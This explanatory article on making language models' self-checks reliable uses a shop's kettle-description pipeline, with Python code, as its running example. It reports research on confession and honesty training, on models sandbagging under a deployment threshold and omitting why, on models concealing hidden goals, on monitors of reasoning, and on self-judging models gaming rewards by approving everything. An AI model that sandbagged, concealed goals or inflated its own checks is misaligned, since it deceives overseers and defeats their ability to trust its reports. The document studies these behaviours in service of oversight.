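Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives combined results for five evaluations of invented facts. In 42.2% of cases the model invented nothing and confessed nothing, and in another 11% it invented nothing but still confessed. About one in five answers with no invented facts therefore came with a false confession (11 / 53.2). This figure is approximate because the published categories add up to only 95.3%. If the shop rejected every description with a confession, it could lose many good ones.

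False confessions are more common in some models than in others. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits that its training had not aimed to produce, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Anyone who trains a model to confess should therefore measure false confessions as well as missed ones.

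### What training added to simply asking

GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well when asked even before this training, so not all of these results are due to training. ML Safety Newsletter says the trained model was much more likely to confess than by default, but part of that difference comes from asking for a report, because the newsletter's chart compares confessions with what the model volunteered in its main answer.

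Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the behaviour and mark an objective as failed. Before training, it was more often unsure whether anything was wrong.

This improvement is useful, but the model may not have become more honest. The evaluations gave the model an incentive to misbehave in its answer, but not to lie about it afterwards. A model that checked its answers more carefully, or reported failures more readily, would produce the same results. A test of honesty would have to start with a model that gives dishonest reports.

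Results on one evaluation, a sandbagging test, got worse with training. The test's prompt warned that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. Such a report is correct about the answers but not faithful, because it omits why the model gave them.

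The model's private reasoning may be a better source for that missing reason. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the reasoning, the confession or both, and tested whether it could detect influences such as a planted hint. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession mainly covers known requirements, while the reasoning can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model answered without written reasoning, so they could be useful if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

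### Errors the model has not noticed

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Mitra found that training did not improve results on invented facts and may have made them slightly worse, as one would expect if a model repeats its mistakes when it reviews its work.

This limits what honesty training can do for `length_40_to_60`. If the model mistakes 33 words for about 50, `true` is an honest answer even though the text is too short. Rewarding honesty doesn't give the model the correct count. It may help indirectly if it leads the model to check more carefully, although a prompt can include that instruction without any training.

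### Admitting mistakes and revealing hidden goals

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) started with a model that did give dishonest reports, GPT-4.1, and trained it on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answered a school-level question wrongly and, when the user asked whether the answer was true, admitted that it wasn't. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed the answer when asked.

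They then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden goal. In one, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. The system prompt contained the goal and an order to keep it secret. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and, if so, what it was.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden goal (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0 | 0.98 |
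| Details of the goal revealed, across four tasks | 0% | 28–100% |

The trained model admitted to a nonexistent goal in at most 1% of cases. Its ability to pursue hidden goals did not change significantly, so the training made misbehaviour easier to discover without preventing it.

Admitting factual errors evidently carried over to a very different situation, but this doesn't show that the model became more honest in general. The model had to disobey the system prompt to reveal the goal, and training also made it less likely to follow the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues doubt that this weaker compliance is the main reason the model revealed the goal, but it probably contributed.

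The goal was also written in the prompt, so Li and colleagues' model could copy it, whereas Agarwal's recipe model could not copy its learned rule. Li and colleagues' model also revealed goals it had failed to achieve. A self-check needs to report what the model did rather than what the prompt asked for.

Another experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same false answer. Most of the effect on hidden goals disappeared when the training conversations correctly labelled these answers as false, and much of it returned when they labelled them as true, as the model seemed to believe. The training seems to teach a model to report its beliefs, so it won't expose mistakes that the model believes are true.

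### The cost of training a model to make mistakes

Li and colleagues' method in *Spilling the Beans* trains the model to give wrong answers as well as admit them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested a model trained this way on factual questions that the original model could answer. The trained model got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original model when it was asked again.

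They tried to avoid this by training on GPT-4.1's own mistakes, and compared the result with a version trained on wrong answers the model never gave.

| Source of the wrong answers | Errors on facts the original model knew | Admission gap under pressure to conceal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model never gave | 48% | 48 points |
| The model's own mistakes | 11% | 5 points |

The admission gap is how much more often the model rejected its own answer when it was wrong than when it was correct. Training on real mistakes preserved the model's knowledge but barely helped under pressure, and was much less effective at getting the model to reveal hidden goals. This is a problem for self-checks, because developers most want real mistakes reported.

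How strongly the model believes its own mistakes doesn't seem to explain the gap, because training on mistakes it made often worked about as well as training on mistakes it made rarely. The comparison covers one model, with a single training run for most versions.

Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. A company could keep its normal model for users and have a separately trained copy examine the record of that model's work. Li and colleagues found that this arrangement detected slightly fewer hidden goals and revealed fewer details than the original method, but still far outperformed an untrained auditor. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are turned off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't affect the model's answers.

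### Training a model to check its work

Many false passes are errors rather than lies, so a trainer can also reward accurate checking directly. The reward has to come from something other than the model's own check. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns a prompt into a checklist and rewards the share of items that the answer meets. When the same model wrote the answers and judged the items, it could raise its reward by answering "yes" to every item. After 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

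Dash and colleagues call this tendency to approve everything "always-yes collapse" and counter it with correctly labelled examples and a penalty for approving too much. With a separate model as the judge, checklist rewards raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. Confession training avoids the collapse differently, by having a separate judge score the model's report.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and grade them. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The new reward combined the verifier's grade for the proof with a reward for accurate self-assessment:

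```
reward = 0.76 · (proof grade) + 0.24 · (1 − |own grade − proof grade|) · (quality of the analysis)
```

Grades run from 0 to 1. If the model's analysis is sound whenever its grade is right, the possible rewards include:

| Proof | Grade the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and the highest for repairing it. This method deliberately combines the rewards for the proof and the report so that checking also improves the proof. The last factor is included because a verifier can give the right grade for invented reasons, a problem that also appeared in Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini. When Shao and colleagues began scoring the verifier's reasons too, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while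 its grades remained as accurate as before.

When the trained model chose the best of 32 proof attempts by its own grades, the chosen proofs scored significantly higher than the average attempt. But the verifier that scored this test also supplied the training rewards, so the model may partly have learned to predict that verifier's scores. Human experts judged the model's contest proofs, and it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result required a long search with many checks of each proof, so it doesn't show how reliable a single self-assessment is.

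In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own answers also got better at producing them. The training checked those judgements against reference solutions. In the kettle example, a word count could replace the reference solution, and the model would earn a reward whenever `length_40_to_60` agrees with the count.

OpenAI described confessions as a proof of concept that it had not trained at large scale. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues proposed adding confessions to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge doesn't need correct labels. They did not present this as a feature of any released model.

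## Checking the output with code or a second model

Training can make a model's reports more honest, but it doesn't give the model a word count that it lacks. The shop's software can get that count with one line of code. In the rebuilt pipeline below, code counts the words, searches for "best" and checks the identifier against the shop's catalogue. A separate model call judges whether the tone is plain, which is a new constraint.

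### The rebuilt kettle pipeline

The first part of the program runs every test that needs no judgement:

```python
def find_problems(item, catalogue):
    text = item["content"]
    problems = []

    record = catalogue.get(item["id"])
    prices = re.findall(r"£(\d+(?:\.\d\d)?)", text)
    if record is None:
        problems.append("No product has this id.")
    elif record["price"] not in prices:
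        problems.append("The text lacks the price listed for this id.")

    count = len(text.split())
    if not 40 <= count <= 60:
        problems.append(f"The text has {count} words. It needs 40 to 60.")

    if re.search(r"\bbest\b", text, re.IGNORECASE):
        problems.append("The text contains the word 'best'.")

    return problems
```

If the catalogue lists `KET-0417` at £38, the original response produces one message, which gives its length as 33 words. The function collects all the problems before it returns, so one fault can't hide another until the next attempt, as code fences did in Verma's tests. The price test also catches some identifiers that belong to another kettle. Either the price or the identifier may be wrong, so the message doesn't specify which the model should change.

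The rest of the program decides what happens to the description:

```python
item, problems = None, []
for attempt in range(3):
    item = write_description(request, item, problems)
    problems = find_problems(item, catalogue)
    if not problems:
        break

if problems or item["needs_review"] or not tone_is_plain(item["content"]):
    send_to_person(item, problems)
else:
    publish(item)
```

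`write_description` sends the model the request, along with any earlier draft and its problems. `tone_is_plain` starts a fresh conversation and sends only the text and the tone rule. It leaves out the model's own checks because a judge may treat them as evidence.

Self-check fields still have two uses here. A field above `content` that restates the word limit may help the model keep to it, and the program can ignore its value. The model can also use the field `needs_review` to flag a description for human review. If the value is `true`, the program doesn't publish the text, but it still runs every test if the value is `false`. In the invented example of 1,000 descriptions, 20 of the 36 marked `false` for length had the wrong length, compared with a fifth of all descriptions. A reported failure can therefore be worth acting on even when reported passes are nearly worthless. The shop may not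 see many reported failures, though, since the models in Kruthof's study never flagged a constraint as unmet.

### What a repair loop gains

Yuan built a similar loop for ordinary chat requests. The software uses fixed rules to extract explicit requirements, such as a length or a number of items, from the user's prompt. While the model writes, the software counts the length and can control when the answer ends. A separate checker then tests the answer. If it fails, the software sends the model the missed requirements and their targets, and the model rewrites the answer once.

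The table shows how many of 329 Chinese prompts got an answer that met every requirement the rules had extracted. The models came from the Qwen family or used a Qwen base. "Gained" counts prompts where only the loop succeeded, and "lost" counts those where only the model alone did.

| Model | On its own | With the loop | Gained | Lost | With the loop after a fix to length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
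| 3B | 167 | 233 | 66 | 0 | 259 |
| 7B | 209 | 263 | 57 | 3 | 284 |
| 14B | 215 | 268 | 54 | 1 | 281 |
| 7B reasoning | 170 | 217 | 53 | 6 | 238 |

Yuan also tried a generic message that told the model to answer again and meet all the requirements. The 7B model gained 12 answers and lost 10, and the reasoning model gained 16 and lost 10. Unlike the generic retry, the loop gave a specific error message and controlled length during generation. Either could explain the difference in results, and Yuan doesn't separate the two effects.

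The rules were weak at identifying requirements. On two tests with new phrasings, they found about 70% and 84% as many requirements as two annotators agreed on. They also mistook 15% of decoy sentences for requirements. The shop avoids this problem because its developer writes the constraints directly into the program.

### What repairs cost

The loop added 43% to 66% to the generation time per answer. Almost all of that came from the rewrite, since the checks took at most 0.035 seconds per prompt. Each additional compliant answer took about 48 seconds of computing for the 7B model and 156 seconds for the reasoning model.

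Damage to the content is a more serious problem. Yuan compared three methods: rewriting the whole answer, patching only the part that failed, and a conservative method that kept the original unless a repair met every requirement. The table combines two samples of answers that had triggered a repair. The last column gives the range across two models and two AI annotators.

| Method | Answers that met the length, out of 72 | Usable answers made unusable |
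|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12 | – |
| Rewrite everything | 55 | 52–78% |
| Patch the failing part | 60 | 41–65% |
| Conservative | 40 | 21–28% |

Repairs made at most three unusable answers usable in any set of 60. The two annotators agreed only moderately, and one was a Claude model that had also helped with the research, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both still found far more damage than improvement.

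Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how much the requirement matters. Yuan asked two annotators, a Claude model and a GPT model, which answers to 90 prompts a user could accept. The Claude model accepted only a repaired answer for 49 prompts and only the original for 7. The GPT model's counts were much closer, at 18 and 12. When Yuan ruled out every answer that was too short, the counts became 43 and 3 for the Claude model and 19 and 0 for the GPT model. The repaired answer could come from any of the loop's three methods, and no single method consistently beat the original.

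A shop whose page layout breaks when a description has fewer than 40 words should therefore repair the short ones. If the limit is only a preference, the shop may do better to publish a good 38-word description. It could also ask for one more sentence instead of a new description, and keep the first draft for comparison.

The limit of three attempts also matters. Yuan's reasoning model returned three empty answers when given requirements that conflicted, were hard to satisfy or resulted from a misreading, because it looped in its private reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

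### When the checker is wrong

A faulty checker does more harm in a repair loop than in a benchmark, because it can make the model rewrite an answer that was already correct. In the audit described earlier, measurement errors caused more than half of the original checker's reports of broken structural requirements. The checker was mostly reliable on simpler requirements such as length, and the auditors found no measurement errors in 60 of its passes.

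Yuan corrected the checker and rescored the same answers. The 7B model's own successes rose from 186 to 209, so the old checker had failed at least 23 answers that the new one accepted. The loop's net gain for that model fell from 81 answers to 54. The apparent advantage of patching over rewriting was no longer statistically significant.

Of the 176 audited cases that could be scored, the checker judged 114 correctly before the fix and 173 after it. But Yuan had used those same cases to find the faults, so the checker may do worse on new answers. A shop that fixes its checker after an audit should test it on descriptions it didn't use to make the fix.

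### Checkers written by models

A developer can ask a model to write the checking code. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models do this on 222 tasks in which agents call tools, change data or edit code. Each model wrote a checker for every task, and Yin and colleagues ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden test cases, including unusual but valid solutions and attempts to cheat.

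Every model's checkers were better at rejecting bad solutions (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting good ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of bad solutions and accepting 67.4% of good ones. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task, which makes them useless even though they catch every bad solution.

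The agents had tested their checkers, but some tests could only confirm what the agents already assumed. One checker for a software repair accepted changes only in certain files. The agent tested it on a repair in one of those files, and the checker accepted it. More tests like this could not have revealed that the checker rejected valid repairs in other files. In other cases, the agent submitted a checker without seeing it accept a complete solution. One of these checkers identified office items in a shop order using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it rejected all nine valid solutions.

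Yin and colleagues selected these examples to explain failures, so the examples don't show how common each cause is. The kettle program has a similar fault, though. It looks for the catalogue price `38` among the prices in the text, so it would reject a description containing "£38.00" or "38 pounds". A developer who tests it only on descriptions with "£38" won't notice the fault.

A better test set would include a description that gives the price in another acceptable form and, for each rule, a description that breaks only that rule. Yin and colleagues recommend tests like these but haven't measured how much they help. Checkers written by people need such tests too. The researchers had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of confirmed defects in the source materials, mostly a program that counted skipped tests as passes.

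A model can also use labelled examples to write the checking code. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a model outputs marked as right or wrong and had it write a few Python checks. The model then revised the code using examples that the checks had wrongly passed or failed. After 20 rounds, the system kept the best set of checks, which contained one to six functions.

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following. The first two columns of scores use answers by GPT-4.1, and the last uses answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the same prompts.

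| Model that wrote the checks | First version | Final version | Final version on the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1 | 51.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks scored very well. The scores seem to be the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 got 34.7% of the prompts right, so on that measure a check that marked every answer as wrong would score 39.5, the same as the final version of GPT-5.4 mini's checks.

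When GPT-4.1 could call the best set of checks while drafting, its accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. This may overstate the benefit for new prompts, because labels from the same benchmark had guided the search for the checks. The method also needs a model to extract some of the values that its code reads. A shop could try the method by labelling a few hundred descriptions, but it should set some aside for the final test.

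### Evidence from outside the answer

A check needs evidence that doesn't repeat the writer's mistake. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, kept an unusually full record of which checks worked. Their system modifies the software around an agent, tries each change on a few long tasks and keeps the changes that help.

On programming tasks, checks worked poorly when the agent both wrote and graded them. One version improved two tasks but caused new failures elsewhere, at 1.9 times the usual cost. According to the development record, an agent cannot grade tests meant to break its own code. The agent wrote tests that copied its fix or used the code's own formula to calculate the expected result, or it dismissed a failure as a fault in the test.

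The checks that helped on memory tasks compared intermediate results with recorded evidence. In one setting, the agent took notes on a long record, and the software compared each note with its source before saving it. In another, the software replayed logged observations before it let the agent commit to a rule. When Parashar and colleagues turned off self-verification in the second setting, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1. On questions about long conversations, removing checks against retrieved passages lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%.

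Access to evidence wasn't enough on its own. One auditor compared every finished answer with the raw files and rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. Another, for the conversation questions, improved 2 answers and made 6 worse, in three cases by replacing a correct answer with a vague one. Parashar and colleagues conclude that checks work better early, before a mistake spreads. Together the audits helped 7 answers and harmed 15, but these counts are small. If the audits had been equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

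The shop could apply the same idea to the claim that the kettle's handle stays cool. It would extract the facts from the supplier's data sheet, check each one against the passage it came from, and give the model only those facts. A later check can compare the description with that short list. If the data sheet doesn't mention the handle, neither code nor a second model can confirm the claim, and the shop should remove it or ask the supplier.

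### Constraints that code cannot test

However, code can check only a small part of what people ask for. Yuan could use only 209 of the 1,150 prompts in ComplexBench, a benchmark of complicated instructions, because rules could not check every constraint in the others. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 653 constraints by the kind of judgement they require. Only 24% of the labels were for numbers, format or particular words, which code can often check. The rest covered matters such as content, style and factual accuracy.

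The objection is right about the limits of code, but code and a model can each check part of the same request. Yuan's set excluded ComplexBench prompts even if only one constraint needed judgement. In the kettle example, code can check the length, the price and the forbidden word, leaving only the tone to a model. *VerIF* (2025) supports this division, finding that code was more accurate on constraints such as length and keywords, while a model was more accurate on style and content.

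Model judges need testing too, especially on failures. In Lee, Koh and colleagues' benchmark, people judged 555 of the 653 constraints fully met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. The judges they tested were less reliable when a response broke a constraint or only partly met it.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier cases but 56.0% on the harder ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had also helped decide the correct labels. The harder cases were those on which other judges had disagreed, so these scores don't represent everyday use.

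Pan and colleagues found that judges did better when they checked one requirement per call instead of a whole checklist, and when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The shop should therefore ask about tone in a separate call from other style requirements.

It also needs enough examples of bad tone to measure the judge's false-pass rate. *SEQUOR* (2026) gets examples of failure by having models write one answer that meets a constraint and another that deliberately breaks it. This takes little work, but deliberate failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the shop should add real descriptions its staff have rejected.

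### When a different model helps

The simplest second check is to show the text to the same model in a fresh conversation. That worked very well for the software patches in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, but it can't correct a mistake the model repeats. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even though nothing showed which model had written an answer.

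Even with the original answer hidden, 79.0% of the models' new answers to those questions repeated the old error or were compatible with it. It helped somewhat to ask the models for one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, and to base the verdict on that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. For tone, the shop could similarly ask the judge to list every phrase that praises the kettle before deciding whether the text is plain.

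A different model may not repeat the writer's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 open models on reasoning and knowledge questions, using this measure:

```
verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right
```

For the invented kettle filter described earlier, the gain is about one percentage point, from 80% to 81%. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when the checker came from a different model family. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

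Strong models from different companies can be quite alike in this sense. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

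```
effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2·0.56) ≈ 1.4
```

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Across six leading models, judges from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as judges from the same company (0.40). The effective number of judges measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. Adding five small open models to the six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

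Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit with older models. Nine judges from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. On the first dataset, the judges were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where all nine agreed.

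These studies measured the errors that judges share with one another and didn't measure the errors they share with the model that wrote the text. The shop can still expect some shared errors when one leading model checks another, and it can't avoid them simply by choosing a weak judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step as correct and missed the errors of stronger models.

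For the tone check, one capable judge model from another company is a sensible first choice. The shop can compare it with the model that writes the descriptions, and with a small panel of judge models, on the same labelled texts. A panel is worth paying for only if it catches more bad descriptions without rejecting many more good ones.
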